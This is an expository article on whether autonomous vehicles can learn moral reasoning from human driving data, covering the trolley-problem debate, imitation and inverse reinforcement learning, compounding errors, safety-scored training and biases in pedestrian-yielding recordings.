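# Machine ethics for autonomous vehicles: can moral reasoning be learned from driving experience and use data?

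## Background: how a driverless car comes to make moral choices

An autonomous vehicle is a vehicle whose software does all the driving, at least on certain roads and in certain conditions. Most of that driving is routine, such as coming up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road while another car approaches from the opposite direction. The software can pull out wide, which gives the cyclist room but brings the car closer to the oncoming one. It can pass close to the cyclist, which leaves more room for the oncoming car but less for the cyclist. Or it can wait until the road clears, which delays its passenger and anyone behind, who may lose patience and try something dangerous. Probably nobody will be harmed in any of these cases, but each option shifts risk from some people to others. Either an engineer or the drivers whose habits the software copied have in effect decided who bears that risk.

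Human drivers judge by feel how to approach a crosswalk or pass a cyclist, and one driver's habits make little difference overall. But Himmelreich (2018) points out in *Never Mind the Trolley* that a choice about how a car approaches a crosswalk governs every car with the same program at every crosswalk. If passing cyclists slightly more closely caused one extra collision in every ten million passes, no single driver would notice, but a fleet that overtook a hundred million cyclists a year would cause ten more collisions.

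Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines whose own behaviour is morally acceptable. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, distinguished it from the older field of computer ethics, which studies what people do with their computers. Their example was the driverless train, which was already common at airports and, in their words, "ethically oblivious". They thought conscientious engineers would not be enough, because hundreds of people in different teams contribute to a complex machine, and none of them may fully understand how it will respond to a new situation. The machine itself therefore needs some ability to assess its options.

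### Kinds of ethical machine

Ethical capacity is a matter of degree, and the usual scale comes from the philosopher James Moor. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (Moor, 2009) starts with ethical impact agents, whose actions have ethical consequences whether or not anyone intended them, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents are designed with ethical considerations, typically safety, built in, such as a device that warns pilots when the ground is near. Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations, work out what should be done, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Full ethical agents, of which normal adult humans are the main example, also have consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about something) and free will.

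Every car is an ethical impact agent, and a car with automatic emergency braking is an implicit ethical agent. The dispute is over whether a car can be an explicit one. For Moor, an explicit agent acts from ethics and not merely according to it, and a car that has learned to give cyclists room might only be doing the latter. He did not rule out learning as a way to become an explicit agent, and named training a neural network as one possibility. In an earlier version, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) allowed that implicit and explicit agents may in some cases differ only in degree, which makes it harder to classify trained cars cleanly. He preferred to test a machine by asking it for its justifications, because humans disagree too much for a comparison of answers to settle anything. A system that outputs only steering and braking can't give justifications,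 so it can't be tested this way.

A second classification is based on how the system acquires its morality. *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) divides the strategies into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. In a top-down design, engineers write principles into the software, such as leaving a cyclist at least a metre and a half and never crossing the centre line when a vehicle is approaching. In a bottom-up design, the system learns its behaviour from examples or trial and error, without written principles. Hybrids combine the two, for instance by placing written limits on a learned system.

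Written principles work tolerably well when designers can foresee the situations a machine will face. Yale Scientific, a university science magazine, gives the example of a care robot whose patient refuses medication, a case its builders can plan for. Situations on the road are harder to foresee. The principles that philosophers propose also often lead to incompatible recommendations, or to none. Allen and colleagues add that some principles cannot be computed, because the consequences of any action continue without limit. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment* (2023) reports that such top-down methods were nonetheless the mainstream in AI safety until recently, and describes newer work that infers moral preferences entirely from human behaviour or text.

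The difficulty with the bottom-up approach is deciding what the system should aim for. Wallach (2007) traced the approach to evolution, child development and learning theory, and asked how anyone would specify a goal such as the survival of the "most moral". Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) noted that "values" can mean either what people happen to prefer or ethical principles that one can reasonably defend, and we come to know these in different ways. Tesla's claim that its cars learn human values from driving data relies on the first sense. Ten thousand recordings of drivers passing cyclists will show how much room people give, but working out how much they ought to give requires moral argument as well as data.

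### The trolley problem and its critics

Public discussion has mostly focused on catastrophes rather than cases like the cyclist. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot described a trolley whose brakes have failed. The driver can stay on course and kill five workmen, or steer onto another track and kill one. Most people think steering is permissible. Most also think that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs, although in both cases one person would die instead of five. The trolley problem, strictly speaking, is to explain this difference. Foot's answer was that the driver must kill either way, whereas the surgeon chooses between killing one person and letting five die.

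Trolley problems about self-driving vehicles date back to at least 1996, when Frances Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance whose designers had to decide beforehand whether it should ever run down pedestrians to get dying patients to hospital (Nyholm, 2023, *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*). *Slow Down That Runaway Ethical Trolley* (Smith, 2015) discusses a variation that the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith put forward in early 2012 to make the modest point that there is not always a single right choice in designing such vehicles and that engineers should not presume to know it. Newspapers then took up the subject, and the Moral Machine survey put similar cases to millions of people. In a typical case, a person appears in front of a car at the mouth of a tunnel, and the car must either hit the person or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger.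 Many people now understand the ethics of driverless cars to be about such crash dilemmas, in which every available action harms someone.

Himmelreich doubts that the crash dilemma deserves its place in the debate. It requires a collision that the car cannot avoid and enough control to choose the victim, and he suspects that these seldom occur together. At low speed the car has time to choose, but the harms are unequal, since a pedestrian may die where a passenger would only be injured by hitting a wall. At a speed that would kill the passenger, the car probably has little control left. He raises this as a worry and leaves the engineering facts open. He does not rely on the easier argument that dilemmas are rare, because over enough miles they will occur and the software will do something. He also objects that a dilemma calls for one individual's verdict, when a society full of disagreement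 has to find a compromise, and that it stipulates outcomes a real car could only estimate.

Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, develops that last complaint from the mathematics. She takes the likeliest model of a driverless car to be a partially observed Markov decision process, a standard way of describing a series of decisions by a machine that cannot see everything. At each moment $t$ the world is in some state $s_t$ (where everyone is, how fast they are moving), which the sensors reveal only in part. The software therefore keeps a belief, a probability for each possible state, and updates it with every reading. A policy is the function that turns what the car senses, here summed up in that belief, into a driving action $a_t$. The best policy is the one that maximises

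$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where $R$ is a numerical reward and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In the cyclist example, the pass is therefore the last in a series of decisions. Eighty metres back, easing off the accelerator has almost no downside and keeps every option open, and a good policy will seldom leave the car with only bad options. The trolley case leaves out these earlier decisions. Roff adds that a learning system would have to go through crash dilemmas hundreds or thousands of times, with somebody marking which outcome was right, and people disagree about which outcome is right. Her account relies on reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in pursuit of a reward, whereas much of the training of real cars starts from recorded human driving. Her point about sequence and uncertainty holds for both methods.

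The best defence of the dilemmas concedes much of this. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, compares them to the ideal gas law. No gas is ideal, yet the law describes how pressure, volume and temperature depend on one another in real gases. A dilemma likewise simplifies a situation to show which features make an act right or wrong. Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An autonomous vehicle could ram the motorcyclist and save the crowd, or it could brake. If only the amount of harm mattered, the vehicle would have to ram the motorcyclist. Hardly anyone will accept that, so something else must matter too, and the difference between doing harm and allowing it is an obvious candidate.

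As for uncertainty, Keeling answers with the ordinary theory of decision under risk, on which the car should take the action with the highest value of

$$\sum_i cr(\omega_i)\,u(x_i)$$

Here $cr(\omega_i)$ is the probability that the world is in condition $\omega_i$, and $u(x_i)$ is the moral value of what the action would then bring about. Dilemmas bear only on $u$. An example with invented figures shows why that matters for ordinary driving. Suppose waiting behind the cyclist counts as a loss of 1 unit, passing involves no loss if the cyclist holds a straight line, and an injury to a wobbling cyclist counts as a loss of 1,000. If the chance of a wobble is 1 in 2,000, passing has an expected loss of 0.5, so the car should pass. If the injury instead counts as 10,000, with the same odds, the expected loss rises to 5 and the car should wait. Sensors and data can supply the odds, but no amount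 of sensor readings can determine how heavily to weigh an injury against a few seconds' delay.

Keeling agrees that dilemmas are hopeless as a procedure for the car to run through before a crash, because they assume knowledge the car lacks and rules that a learned system does not contain. He thinks they belong in discussions among the engineers, philosophers and others who design the car. Lawlor (2022) gives an example of such reasoning in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*. He argues that a car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path unless it can do so without imposing risks on others, and that this follows even for people who would divert the trolley. He bases this on moral and legal responsibility. Nyholm observes that students are told to set responsibility aside in classroom trolley cases, but on a real road it may matter a great deal who created the danger.

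The disagreement is narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Himmelreich and Roff are right about where most of the risk lies, and Keeling is right that someone has to decide which outcomes count as bad and how much weight each gets. But in his formula, Keeling assumes that the car has a $u$ an engineer can set, and whether it does depends on how its makers built it.

### From sensors to steering

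In a modular driving system, a separate program handles each stage. One identifies the objects around the car, another predicts where they will go, a planner compares possible paths, and a controller turns the chosen path into steering and braking. The planner commonly gives each path a score, with penalties for coming close to people, braking harshly, and causing delay. An engineer who thinks the car passes cyclists too closely can find the relevant penalty and raise it.

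An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one trained neural network that turns sensor input into steering and braking. A neural network is a very long calculation containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training data are the examples used to set those numbers, such as video of a road paired with what the human driver did next. The training program compares the network's output with the recorded action, adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The resulting policy will leave some distance between the car and cyclists, but there may be no single number in the network that represents that distance. To change the distance, engineers generally change the examples or the way they score the results, then train the network again.

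The contrast between modular and end-to-end systems is less sharp in practice. Modular systems use many neural networks, particularly for recognising objects, and makers of end-to-end systems can add hand-written checks. A modular system is also not necessarily top-down, since its planner may have learned its penalties from human driving.

Automated cars also differ in how much of the driving a person still does. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades automation from 0 to 5. Level 2 is driver assistance, in which the software steers and brakes while a human must supervise and stays responsible. At level 3 the software drives in set conditions, but a person must take back control on request. Level 4 needs no human within its permitted area, and level 5 would need none anywhere. Himmelreich reserves "autonomous vehicle" for levels 4 and 5. Other writers use looser terms. Nyholm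 describes the man who died in 2016, when his Tesla on Autopilot hit a white truck, as the first person to die in a self-driving car, although Autopilot was driver assistance and the man was supposed to be supervising it.

The large American fleets of late 2026 differ on both counts. Alphabet's Waymo carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. Its software relies heavily on neural networks but keeps an explicit description of surrounding objects, and a separate layer checks the planned path. Tesla uses end-to-end networks both in its own robotaxis and in customers' cars, where it sells the system as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a form of driver assistance.

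### Three questions

People who disagree about whether a car can learn ethics are often answering different questions. Allen and colleagues recognized this early. They set aside whether a machine could be genuinely ethical so they could work on getting it to act as if it were, and they treated responsibility for its harms as a separate problem.

One can investigate whether a trained car behaves acceptably by watching what it does around cyclists and other people. Whether it judges morally depends on how it arrives at that behaviour, because moral judgement means deciding what ought to be done by recognising and weighing the reasons for and against it. A further question is whether people can rely on the car in situations it has not met before, and hold someone to account when it does harm.

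Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A car might give every cyclist ample room because most drivers in its training data did, even if nothing in its network represents a cyclist as someone who can be hurt. A conscientious person can judge well and still drive dangerously when tired. A fleet could have an excellent safety record, yet the family of the one cyclist it killed might learn that nobody at the company could have foreseen the failure.

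## Learning values by copying human drivers

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, has made the fullest industry case that a car can learn values from drivers. In an October 2025 talk at a computer vision workshop, published as *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025), he said that Tesla started with a modular system because it was easier to debug, then moved to a single end-to-end network partly because "codifying human values is really difficult". In a post on X, quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he wrote that driverless cars are "constantly subject to mini-trolley problems" and that robots trained on human data "learn values that are aligned with what humans value".

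His simplest example is braking for an obstacle. The car can keep its speed and brake late, or brake early and slow down gently. Braking too early wastes time, braking too late is uncomfortable, and the right balance depends on the car's speed. Drivers find this balance without thinking, but few could write down the rule they follow.

A large puddle on a two-way road is harder to write rules for. An engineer might write one rule against entering the oncoming lane, which is usually a bad idea, and another for avoiding puddles. The engineer then needs a third rule for when the first two conflict, which must account for whether a car is coming and whether the road is open enough for the software to see one. In Elluswamy's video, the view is clear, the oncoming lane is empty, and the Tesla drives around the puddle.

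Elluswamy also showed a clip of a Tesla waiting for the last chicken to cross a road, although there was no risk of a collision. In another clip, a Tesla with nobody inside reversed and drove around geese standing in the road. He said the software had understood which birds meant to cross. The clips show only that it behaved differently in the two cases, and whether a car can have or state reasons for what it does is a separate question.

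Elluswamy repeated the argument twice in 2026. In February, in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), he called the puddle a "tiny trolley problem" and joked that a modular system would need a chicken leg detector. In June, in another talk also titled *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), he responded to people who think a professor made up such problems. He said driving is full of them and the values involved are very hard to code explicitly.

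Others in the industry dismiss trolley problems. David Twohig, formerly of Waymo, says in Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) that journalists and philosophers discuss them but engineers do not, because engineers design the car never to get into that position. But Twohig is mostly talking about crash dilemmas, and Elluswamy about the kind of small everyday trade-offs that Himmelreich wanted ethicists to study.

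The examples are better evidence that values are hard to code than that a car has learned the right ones. When to brake is largely a matter of comfort for the people in the car, so it is sensible to copy what drivers do. But when a driver pulls out to avoid a puddle, part of the risk falls on oncoming drivers, and the recordings don't show whether they would have agreed to it. Google DeepMind (2020) raised the general problem that if a machine learns its goals from human behaviour, somebody still has to choose which behaviour and justify the choice.

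The London company Wayve reached the same position earlier. In 2019 it wrote that intelligent behaviour "cannot be hand-coded, but can be learned through experience" (quoted in Craig, *Driving like a human*, 2019). Tesla announced its own switch in 2023, and Mollman's *Telling Elon Musk ‘I told you so’ over Tesla’s autonomous-driving pivot* (2025) reports that Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, found this gratifying. Tesla learns from its customers' driving. Wayve instead combines recordings from its own fleets in London, the Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo with data from carmakers and other fleets, as its *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes.

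Kendall is also more open about the choices involved. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he said that Wayve's recordings of human driving show where a driver goes from "helpfully assertive" to "unhelpfully aggressive", and that the company can draw a clear line there. The recordings can show how drivers vary, but Wayve judges one end of the range to be unhelpful. Kendall added that carmakers want a driving personality that suits their brand, so some of what the car learns will depend on what a manufacturer wants to sell.

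Some of what the software learns also depends on the country. Kendall reported that safety and smoothness carried over almost unchanged from one country to another, but road signs, navigation and driving cultures did not. For example, American drivers turn right at red lights, and the software had to learn not to do this in Germany. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Wayve needed 500 hours of American data to approach its British performance. Elluswamy, by contrast, said in June that the first version Tesla shipped in China had learned from no Chinese driving. If that version drove well, much of driving must be the same in China as where the software was trained. But it could not have learned from Chinese drivers what they expect of one another.

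### From recorded driving to a policy

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the actions recorded from human drivers. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the training data are pairs of a situation $s$ and an action $a$. The situation is what the sensors recorded over the last few seconds, along with the car's speed and route, and the action is what the driver then did with the steering and pedals. Elluswamy puts the input at roughly two billion tokens (small units of data) for thirty seconds of video, and the output at two tokens, one for steering and one for acceleration.

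For each situation the network gives every possible action a probability, written $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, where $\theta$ stands for all its adjustable numbers. Training looks for the $\theta$ that minimises the average

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)$$

over the $N$ recorded pairs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, gives the same loss in a slightly more general form. If the network gave a probability of 0.9 to what the driver actually did, that pair adds about 0.1 to the sum. If it gave 0.01, the pair adds 4.6. The loss contains no term for harm, law or courtesy, so these affect the policy only as far as they affected the drivers.

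Suppose, with invented numbers, that 93% of recorded drivers go round the puddle when the road is clear, and 3% do so when a car is approaching. On the clear road, a network that assigns a 50% probability to going round has an average loss of 0.69. The loss falls to 0.25 at 93% and rises to 0.33 at 99%. The minimum is at exactly 93%, so training teaches the network to match how often people do something, whether or not they were right to do it.

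An engineer then has to decide how the car will use those probabilities. If it picks actions at random in the learned proportions, it will pull out in front of an approaching car 3 times in 100, just as people do. If it always takes the most probable action, it will never pull out in that situation. The second method is clearly better here, but it would also copy any bad habit that most drivers share.

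The form of the loss matters even more when a system predicts a single action rather than a set of probabilities. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), which trains a policy in a driving simulator, penalises the square of the difference between predicted and recorded steering. This pulls the prediction towards the average of the drivers' choices, which may not be reasonable even if each choice is. If half the drivers pass a fallen branch on the left and half on the right, and nothing in the scene indicates which they will choose, the prediction with the lowest loss is straight ahead into the branch. Engineers know this problem well and have methods that keep the alternatives separate.

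### How the fleet chooses its lessons

Most driving is uneventful, so a network trained equally on all of it would get very few examples of less common situations, such as puddles. Elluswamy says Tesla's fleet can produce about 500 years of driving every day, far more than the company could store. Tesla therefore looks for interesting moments before collecting anything. Engineers can set a trigger for a particular kind of event, or use small neural networks to look for specific scenes, such as a school bus or a fire engine crossing. They can also compare the driving model's predictions with what then happened, and collect the cases where the two differed.

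Scale matters a great deal for rare events. Five hundred years of driving a day is about 4.4 million hours. If a situation arises once in 100,000 hours (another invented figure), the fleet will meet it about 44 times a day, while someone who drives 300 hours a year would wait over three centuries for it. Elluswamy's best evidence that this works is a highway clip in which the car ahead starts to slide. The Tesla brakes hard before the other car has hit the barrier and bounced back into its path. He attributes this to training on many such cases. The clip fits that explanation, but we can't tell from one selected success how often the software misses the warning.

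Triggers also change what the network learns about ordinary preferences. Suppose 1,000 drivers meet the puddle while a car is approaching. Thirty pull out and 970 stay in their lane. A trigger for sudden steering might record all 30 but only 97 of the others, perhaps because those 97 began to swerve and then changed their minds. A network trained on these 127 examples will give pulling out a probability of 24% instead of 3%. Engineers can correct for this by weighting the examples, provided they know how the trigger skewed the sample. The people who write the triggers therefore influence how much risk the car will take with an oncoming driver before any training starts. Bias and law-breaking in the recordings themselves add to the problem.

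With two billion input tokens, the network may also learn a pattern that happens to match the drivers' actions but isn't the reason for them. Elluswamy gives the example of a car that learns to brake because tree branches are shaking. On the training data, such a car could appear to value what people value. The difference would show only on a windy day with a clear road, or when a hazard appeared on a calm day.

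### Working back from behaviour to values

Behaviour cloning produces a policy in which any values remain implicit. Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to extract those values by searching for a reward that would explain the observed behaviour.

A softmax choice model is a simple way to do this. It assumes that people usually take the option they value more, but not always, and that they are more consistent when the difference is large. If $U_r$ is the value of going round the puddle and $U_t$ the value of driving through it, the model says

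$$P(\text{round})=\frac{e^{U_r}}{e^{U_r}+e^{U_t}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad U_r-U_t=\ln\frac{P(\text{round})}{1-P(\text{round})}$$

With the invented figures above, the difference in favour of going round is $\ln(0.93/0.07)=2.59$ on a clear road and $\ln(0.03/0.97)=-3.48$ with a car approaching. The approaching car therefore lowers the difference by about 6.1 units, which cuts the odds of going round by a factor of roughly 430. In this limited sense, Elluswamy is right that behaviour carries information about values nobody wrote down. An engineer guessing the penalty for an approaching car might well have been far off.

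It is much less clear which motives the 6.1 units reflect. A driver might stay in lane to avoid being hurt, to avoid hurting someone else, or because it is illegal to force another car to brake. All three motives would produce the same 3%. If the oncoming vehicle were a bicycle, which poses little danger to the driver, a driver motivated by self-preservation might pull out, while one concerned about others would wait. If the recordings contain few such cases, the network could learn either policy and fit the data equally well.

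Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the general problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For any observed behaviour, many reward functions make that behaviour optimal. One of them is a reward of zero for everything, since then no action is better than any other. Multiplying a reward by any positive number also leaves the best behaviour unchanged. With Daishi Harada, Ng and Russell had shown a year earlier that one can go further and replace a reward $R$ with

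$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next situation, $\gamma$ discounts the future as before, and $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to situations. The additions cancel from one moment to the next, apart from an amount fixed by the starting point, so the same policies remain optimal. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell preferred rewards that made the observed actions better than the alternatives by a wide margin, and rewards that were small and simple. Those are reasonable preferences, but they belong to the researcher and do not come from the driver.

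Drivers' behaviour also depends on their beliefs, which makes their values harder to infer. In Keeling's formula, a decision depends on how likely an outcome is multiplied by how bad it is. A driver who gives a collision a 1 in 1,000 chance and counts it as a loss of 1,000 will act exactly like one who gives it a 1 in 10,000 chance and counts it as a loss of 10,000. Some of the 3% who pulled out may also have valued the other driver's safety as much as anyone but misjudged the speed of the approaching car. To infer their values from their behaviour, the engineer must first assume something about what they believed and how often they make mistakes.

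More varied data, such as data that includes bicycles, lorries and roads where drivers can see a long way, can narrow the range of explanations. But this works best for things that drivers often trade off against each other. In a 2022 column excerpted by the Santa Fe Institute, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubted that inverse reinforcement learning was close to handling ideas such as kindness, which depend far more on context than anything it had worked well for.

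### Measuring concern for others

One well-known attempt picked out a single value and measured it. In 2019 Wilko Schwarting and colleagues at MIT and Delft published *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, which borrowed the idea of social value orientation from psychology. It describes how a person weighs their own gains against someone else's by an angle $\varphi$:

$$g=\cos(\varphi)\,r_{\text{self}}+\sin(\varphi)\,r_{\text{other}}$$

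Here $r_{\text{self}}$ and $r_{\text{other}}$ are the rewards to the two drivers, and $g$ is what the first driver tries to maximise. At 0° the first driver is purely selfish, at 45° both rewards count equally, and at 90° only the other driver's reward counts. A negative angle describes a driver who would give up some reward to make the other worse off.

An invented example shows how to infer the angle. A driver can let another car merge, which would delay her by one second and save the other driver three. The formula favors letting the car in if $3\sin\varphi>\cos\varphi$, or when her angle is above about 18°. If she lets it in, her angle is probably above that. If a moment later she refuses to give up one second to save another driver one second, her angle is probably below 45°. The MIT software made this kind of inference continuously from how the surrounding cars moved, treating each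 encounter as a game in which every driver responds to the others. The researchers tested it on recordings of American highway traffic and on simulated merges and left turns. Accounting for the angle cut the error in predicting human drivers' paths by 25%.

That is good evidence that drivers differ in how much they give way, and that the difference is regular enough to be useful. It is weaker evidence about their values, because the researchers must assume what counts as a reward for each driver before the method can find the angle. A driver who doesn't let anyone merge may be selfish, or may not have checked his mirror. The software also estimated other people's angles to predict how they would drive, not to find out how considerate a car should be.

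Later researchers set the angle themselves instead of measuring it. Behrad Toghi and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, trained simulated vehicles whose reward included the progress of the cars around them. More merges succeeded and traffic flowed better than when the vehicles were selfish. With this design, someone has to choose how much weight to give the other cars' progress. Recordings might show that the average driver is at, say, 20°, but a company that wants its cars to be more considerate than average will have to pick a higher number and justify it.

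### Small errors that grow

Even if all these problems were solved and everyone wanted to copy the drivers in the data, a car trained to copy them could still drive badly. The recordings mostly show situations that good driving leads to. Once the car makes a mistake, it may end up in a situation the drivers rarely faced, such as being half a metre too close to a cyclist and still drifting. Engineers call this distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. Because the car has few examples of how to recover, it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from the situations it was trained on.

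Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance of a mistake at each step when the policy is in situations the expert would have reached, and $T$ the number of steps. If $J$ is the total cost of a drive, with at most 1 unit of cost per step, then

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

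where $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy. The square has a simple origin. There are $T$ steps at which the first mistake could happen, and in the worst case every one of the up to $T$ steps after it goes wrong as well.

The policy in the CARLA study acts 20 times a second, so ten seconds of driving is 200 steps. If the chance of a mistake were 1 in 100,000 at each step and mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, the expected number in that time would be 0.002. The worst-case bound is 0.4, 200 times as many, and it quadruples each time the drive doubles in length. Ross and colleagues show that mistakes do accumulate this badly in some problems.

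Mistakes on the road are usually easier to recover from than that, because a driver who drifts ten centimetres can steer back, and ordinary recordings contain many small corrections. Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy, DAgger, in which the learner drives, an expert marks what they would have done in each situation the learner got into, and the engineers add those examples to the training data. The extra cost then grows only in proportion to $T$, as long as the expert could have recovered from a single wrong action. They tested DAgger on a kart-racing video game, where crashes are harmless, but on a public road someone has to be ready to take the wheel while the learner drives.

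Quadratic growth may be avoidable even without this remedy. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that training with the logarithmic loss given earlier can make the growth linear, using recordings alone. Their proof assumes that the network can represent the expert's policy and uses the same policy at every step, and that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. The last assumption fits driving poorly, since people facing the puddle do not all do the same thing. When experts vary, the growth is generally quadratic again unless a condition like the ability to recover from mistakes is met.

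Steering raises another difficulty because it varies continuously instead of having a fixed number of options. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites evidence that errors in continuous control can grow exponentially, and that no change to the learning procedure can prevent this. Its remedies are to add exploratory recordings to the data and to have the policy commit to several actions at a time. Together, these results make it hard to say in general how fast a copying car's errors will grow, since that depends on the road, the data and how easy it is to recover.

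Experiments confirm that driving software's accuracy on recordings is a poor guide to how well it drives. An open-loop test compares a network's output with what the recorded driver did, and the output has no effect on the rest of the recording. In a closed-loop test, the network's actions change what it sees next, as they would on a road. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) compared several planners and found that the most accurate ones in open loop were often not the best in closed loop. *From Imitation to Optimization* (2025) describes a cloned policy that had low error on recordings it had not trained on but drove poorly when it was in control.

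Elluswamy said much the same in his October talk. If a company only trains on a lot of recorded driving, he warned, "your open-loop performance might look amazing" and still not carry over to how the car drives. He considers evaluation the hardest part of the project. Tesla uses a second neural network to generate video of what the cameras would see after each action, so that engineers can test the driving network in closed loop. He showed a scene where an older version of the driving network had passed too close to a pedestrian and a newer version, replaying it, moved over much earlier. His team evidently had a view about how much room a pedestrian should get, and used it to judge whether the network's imitation of human drivers was good enough.

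### When caution and danger cost the same

A loss that measures only the distance from human driving can also penalise a harmless error as much as a deadly one. Suppose a recorded driver brakes hard and stops three metres behind a stationary van. One network predicts a stop four metres further back, and another predicts one four metres further forward. Both have a squared error of 16, but the second car would hit the van. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a basic flaw in imitation learning for cars, and adds that a path very close to the human one can still be unsafe, as when a car overtakes slightly too wide and leaves its lane.

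The logarithmic loss has a similar problem because it depends only on the probability the network assigned to the driver's actual action. If that probability was 90%, the loss is the same whether the remaining 10% was assigned to braking a little earlier or to accelerating into a pedestrian.

Shang and colleagues respond by adding a second source of guidance. Their network chooses among a fixed set of possible paths, and a simulator gives each path a safety score:

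$$\text{score}=NC\times DAC\times\frac{5\,EP+5\,TTC+2\,C}{12}$$

$NC$ stands for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault and $DAC$ for staying on the drivable road. Because these two multiply everything else, doing badly on either lowers the whole score. The other terms are progress along the route, keeping enough time before a possible collision, and comfort. The network first learns to favour paths that are both close to the human one and safe by this measure. It then trains on pairs of paths, in which the better path has the best combined rating and the worse one looks very similar but scores badly for safety. This teaches the network to tell apart paths that imitation confuses.

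The resulting policy scored 90.0 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real driving recordings. The best method based on imitation alone scored 1.9 points lower, and the human drivers scored 94.8. PDM-Closed, a planner that uses hand-written rules, scored almost as high as the policy, at 89.1, when it was given perfect information about its surroundings and didn't have to detect them. The comparison favours PDM-Closed because it optimises many of the quantities that the benchmark measures.

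Elluswamy's argument still holds in part. The DriveDPO team didn't have to write down how drivers take a bend or ease past a parked van, and recordings are a good source for that. But a measure of similarity could not distinguish stopping short of the van from hitting it, so the team used a formula. Somebody had to choose its weights, which were 5 each for progress and time to collision and 2 for comfort.

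## Bad habits in driving data and attempts to correct them

The recordings that a driving network learns from include drivers' bad habits. Some, such as running a red light, are obvious from a single clip, while others only become visible when someone counts thousands of encounters.

### Who drivers stop for

For *Using Infrastructure to Boost Safety in a PNT World*, Haddad and Bhat (2025) filmed two intersections in Austin, Texas, around the clock in spring and early summer 2024, one for 18 days and the other for 36. The US Department of Transportation funded the work. Research assistants went through the video frame by frame and logged 20,995 crossings. For each pedestrian they noted apparent gender, age group, skin tone (in three bands of a standard colour scale) and any visible signs of homelessness, such as a shopping cart full of belongings. After the researchers dropped incomplete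 records, 17,251 crossings remained, of which 2,767 involved an encounter with a vehicle.

The study examines who crosses illegally (against the signal or outside the crosswalk) and, separately, whom drivers fail to yield to. About 8% of crossings were illegal. Other things being equal, men were 57% more likely than women to cross illegally, and people with signs of homelessness were 178% more likely than people without. Compared with light-skinned pedestrians, those with dark skin were 50% more likely to cross illegally, and those with medium skin tones were 13% less likely.

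Drivers failed to yield in 13.3% of encounters, with a rate of 34.8% when the pedestrian was crossing illegally and 12.4% when they were not. Drivers will therefore yield less often to a group that crosses illegally more often, even if they pay no attention to who is crossing. To separate the two effects, Haddad and Bhat included how people crossed in their statistical model of yielding. Drivers were still 22% more likely to fail to yield to men than to women, and 22% more likely to fail to yield to people with medium or dark skin than to people with light skin. They were also 85% more likely to fail to yield to pedestrians who looked over 40, and 113% more likely to fail to yield to people with signs of homelessness.

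These are relative increases. Drivers failed to yield to light-skinned pedestrians in 12.5% of encounters, so 22% more means fewer than three extra failures per hundred encounters. The estimates for gender and skin tone are barely significant at the 95% level, the figure for homelessness is based on about 58 encounters, and one of the two intersections is on a university campus. The researchers suggest that the age effect may have more to do with walking speed than appearance. But the result for skin tone agrees with earlier American field experiments they review, in which drivers also yielded less often to Black pedestrians.

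*Unyielding Bias* (Wolman, 2025), the University of Texas's own account of the project, describes two hypothetical pedestrians who step out against the signal, a well-dressed white woman with a laptop bag and a Black man with a shopping cart. Chandra Bhat, who led the research, warned that a driverless car trained on this footage "would replicate what we're seeing now". This is a forecast, since his team studied drivers and did not train a car. It could come true without anyone labeling pedestrians by race or housing status, because the network can lower its imitation loss by using anything in the video that helps predict what the driver does.

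As with the puddle, how much of the pattern a car would reproduce depends on how it picks its actions. A rough calculation from Haddad and Bhat's published coefficients implies that drivers fail to yield about 24% of the time to a young, light-skinned woman crossing alone against the signal in the afternoon. The rate is about 57% for a young, dark-skinned man with signs of homelessness who crosses in the same way. A car that picked its actions at random in the learned proportions would reproduce those rates. A car that took the most probable action every time would always stop for the woman and never for the man. If both crossed legally, this car would always stop for both.

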